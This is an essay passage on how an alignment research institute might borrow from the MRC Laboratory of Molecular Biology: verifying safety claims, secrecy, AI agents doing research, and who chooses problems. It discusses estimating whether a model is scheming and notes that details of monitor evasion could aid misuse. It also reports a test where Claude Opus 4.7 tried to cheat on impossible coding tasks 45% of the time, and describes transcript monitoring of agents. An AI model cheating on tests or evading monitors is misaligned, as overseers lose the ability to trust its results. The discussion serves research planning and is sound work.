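A crystallographer can calculate the X-ray pattern that a proposed structure should produce and compare it with the photograph. Watson and Crick's three-chain model of DNA failed quickly because Franklin and Wilkins had data that contradicted it. Patient funders could therefore expect to learn eventually whether the answer they had paid for was correct.

Alignment researchers often can't run the equivalent test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who include Resolution's Geoffrey Irving, point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the main question is whether a very capable system will act against people once it is in use, and that nobody can safely deploy one to find out. Researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much a proxy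 reveals about the real system, and experts can disagree about that even when the experiment was perfect.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon the idea. A similar mistake about superintelligence could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

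Most alignment researchers work on current systems, which give them feedback. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Lindsey's team also investigates real incidents, which are the closest the field gets to direct data. Peers can therefore check a claim about why a current model misbehaved much better than a claim that a method will still work on a system smarter than they are.

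Experienced researchers agree to some extent about which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers would agree with the recorded preference in these pairs 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This supports the LMB's habit of letting informed colleagues judge each other, but researchers presumably agree less about the excluded pairs. People trained in the same small field may also share the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

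Bowkis and colleagues explain why shared mistakes matter when deciding whether a model is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result twice as likely from a harmless model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is harmless are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1, and the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth no more than one paper, and the chance would then be 33%. An institute whose groups use different methods gives its reviewers better evidence than one whose groups agree because they all use the same methods.

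Several practices can give peers something firmer to judge. One team can plant a flaw in a model and see whether another team's method finds it. Mathematicians can check a proof, though somebody still has to decide whether the theorem applies to real AI systems. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, recommends in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that interpretability be grounded in testable tasks on current models. Reviewers can also ask whether other groups have adopted a method, as the LMB's managers do.

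All of these can turn back into short-term measures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but notes that researchers can put numbers on common failures such as deception and flattery. If a group leader's job depends on those numbers, the group will work on whatever improves them. An institute can reduce this problem by using tests to check a group's claims and letting people who have read the work decide the group's future.

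An alignment institute would therefore have to adapt the LMB's trust in its scientists. It should probably pay rival groups to try to break its most important results, as Crick did at the LMB's yearly seminars without being paid for it.

### Instruments that somebody else owns

Perutz and Kendrew needed only one engineer to build them an X-ray source with a stronger beam than any commercial one. No independent alignment institute can build a frontier model in the same way, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

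A frontier model is closer to Kendrew's whale protein than to Broad's X-ray tube, though, because it is what researchers study. The instruments for studying it can be cheap. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one called the J++ lens. An earlier version translated a model's internal activity partway through a calculation into concepts that people can read. It averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added a lot of noise. The new version sorts the activity into clusters, treats each separately and mostly discards the bad ones. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

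Ayonrinde led this project on a fellowship at Anthropic. The code is public, and an online demonstration runs on a Qwen model, which outsiders can download and examine. This is a good sign for institutes that want to build their own instruments. But the project improved a tool Anthropic's permanent team had already invented, so it is weaker evidence that outsiders can invent one from scratch.

It is also unclear how far results from smaller models carry over to frontier ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the best training methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But some behaviour appears only in the newest models. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A researcher who studied only older or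 smaller models could underestimate how much reasoning a frontier model can do without writing it down.

OpenAI thinks that companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. Companies do have this advantage at the moment, but largely because they decide who gets access. They also have an interest in keeping critics working on theory.

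An alignment institute can pay engineers to build new instruments, much as the LMB does, but it won't have the same control over its research material unless a company or government grants it. The institute can therefore develop tools on models that anyone can download, and negotiate for enough time with frontier models to test whether the tools still work. It should run these tests before it commits a group to several years of work that depends on the results.

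### Open doors

Perutz could leave the locks off the doors because the laboratory held little worth stealing. Anyone who read his results could learn how haemoglobin works, and that did no harm. Some LMB scientists worried about rivals, but the laboratory had no product to protect until much later.

AI companies keep commercial secrets, but they also have better reasons for secrecy. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Alignment researchers sometimes have to withhold results too, because a detailed account of how a model evades its monitors could help someone who wants a model to do so. A published test may lose its value if later models learn from it what the testers look for.

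The case for openness is still strong. An alignment method protects the public only if the companies that need it know about it, and outsiders are more likely to notice an assumption that everyone inside an institute shares. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes some results early and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A company can evidently share a good deal of safety research without giving away its models.

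Secrecy can do as much damage inside an institute as outside it. The LMB's canteen worked partly because people could discuss unfinished problems there, but someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement to work with a frontier model can't fully explain their work to a colleague who hasn't. If six people in an institute of 60 sign one, this affects 324 of the 1,770 possible pairs, or 18%. If 20 people sign, the share rises to 45%.

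An institute could ask companies for agreements that cover its whole research staff, so that colleagues can talk freely with each other while keeping the information inside the institute. Companies may refuse, since each additional person could leak information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a narrower form of openness, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and would report incidents. That would help the public check what Anthropic does, but it wouldn't help a visiting physicist come across new ideas.

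An alignment institute can copy the LMB's canteen unchanged if its researchers can all discuss the same things. It can't copy Perutz's unlocked doors for any room that gives access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can still publish by default if it names in advance the few kinds of result it will hold back.

### What a small group means when AI does the work

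The LMB's usual limit of four to eight people under each leader makes sense if the leader has to know what everyone is doing and people have to do most of the work. AI agents are quickly reducing how much of the work people have to do.

Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the contribution on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. AI was at least a collaborator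 in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work ran without people.

The estimate depends on Claude's ratings of Claude, and it covers AI development in general, so the share for alignment research could differ. But even if the true figure is half as large, six people with such a model can run far more experiments than six people could a year earlier.

Chen and colleagues tested this on alignment. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and used the model's scores on public tests to improve the method. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. However, the researchers had at most eight hours, which is very little for a research problem, so the comparison somewhat favours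 the agents. Surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

Progress on these problems could be scored, which suits AI. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and that it is hard to write a test for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar distinction. He expects agents to become good at designing and running experiments, but groups the invention of new measures with conceptual research and thinks it is often the hardest part.

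Evidence so far on AI's choice of problems points the same way. According to *rTaste* (2026), METR examined four frontier companies and saw no sign that any had handed decisions about research agendas or budgets to agents. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human preference 60% of the time on Baig and colleagues' pairs of safety proposals, compared with 77% for the researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents were reasonably good at finding the general directions but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that people pursued.

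That last comparison rewards agreement with prevailing opinion, and Brenner's 1963 proposal to study the worm would have scored badly on it. The gap between AI and human research judgement may also close. In one of their simplest forecasts, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the recent improvement in AI's research judgement linearly and get a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. For now, though, an alignment institute needs people most for choosing questions and interpreting the answers.

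AI agents could strengthen the case for small groups. They could do much of the work for which Janelia had to set up special project teams, and a leader wouldn't have to hire 20 people and spend the week managing them.

But supervision becomes harder. Perutz stayed at the bench, and an LMB group leader can talk to everyone in the group about their results. Nobody can follow thousands of experiments that way. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people will eventually play a role like that of a funding body assessing the results of a grant. If so, group leaders will face the problem Himsworth had at the MRC of deciding whom to trust, but without his long acquaintance with the scientists. There are also reasons to distrust the agents. In a test that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

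IT之家 reports that the automated systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. These checks are for dangerous behaviour, not scientific mistakes, which are usually harder to spot.

Small groups also help an institute only if they think differently from one another. Pelham worried that members of a large group overlook the alternatives. Ten small groups that all delegate to the same model may overlook them too, because their agents share training data and may miss the same things. *rTaste* found that a team of agents running on one model did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. An institute that wants independent groups should therefore have them use different models where possible, and have people check the most important conclusions without AI help.

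Training is a longer-term problem. At the LMB, students and postdocs learned what makes a good research question by doing experiments, many of which failed. If AI agents do the experiments, beginners will need another way to learn this. That matters little if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but a lot if their forecast is ten or twenty years too early.

Small groups still make sense in alignment research because four to eight people is a sensible limit for conversation and teaching, but a group's size no longer limits how much it can do. Managers of an alignment institute will have to ration computing power and the time people spend checking results, as Perutz rationed bench space.

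### Who should choose the problems

Letting scientists choose their own problems suited the LMB because the MRC did not need any particular discovery. If the work on haemoglobin had failed, the double helix would still have justified the money. Alignment researchers have a more specific goal, which may require solving several problems at once.

Suppose that $n$ groups each work on a different problem, and let $x_i$ be how completely group $i$ solves its own, from 0 to 1. Two simple extremes for the value of all their work are

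$$V_{\text{discovery}}=\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{safety}}=\min(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Some research problems need only one great success, while in others the weakest part determines the result, as when a model is honest and obedient in every respect except one that matters. If each of ten groups has an independent 20% chance of solving its problem, the chance of at least one success is 89%, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 10 million. If a coordinated effort could move people and money to the problems that are going badly and raise each group's chance to 90%, the chance that all ten succeed would be 35%.

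Some alignment work resembles the second case. Somebody has to test a model for each serious kind of misbehaviour before a company releases it, and investigate incidents afterwards. Researchers who follow their own curiosity may leave dull but necessary tests undone. The Human Genome Project had a similar structure.

The case for coordination depends on the coordinator knowing which problems to work on, and nobody knows that yet. OpenAI concedes that it can't tell which approaches will last, and wants independent work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He starts from a graph by his colleague Chris Olah of how hard the problem might turn out to be. If alignment is easy, most of the remaining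 work is careful engineering that a manager can plan, but if it is very hard, the necessary idea may not exist yet, and a plan drawn up now would probably leave it out.

A director has no special ability to resolve this. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks people find hardest to judge, along with deciding whether a model is safe. Janelia's directors found that their campus drifted towards conventional work unless they resisted it, so neither central direction nor freedom guarantees variety.

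The LMB suggests a middle course, since Perutz pursued his long-term goals for it mostly by deciding whom to hire and keep. An alignment institute could list the problems that seem important, identify which ones nobody is working on, and hire a group leader who already wants to solve one of them. That leader would still choose the method and could change direction.

Letting researchers choose their own problems should work almost unchanged in exploratory alignment research, where one success can make up for many failures. It is unsuitable for testing and monitoring particular models, which require a fixed list of tasks and someone responsible for each. Because those tasks often have a clear measure of success, AI agents may take over much of that work before exploratory research, leaving people more time for problems nobody has yet identified.
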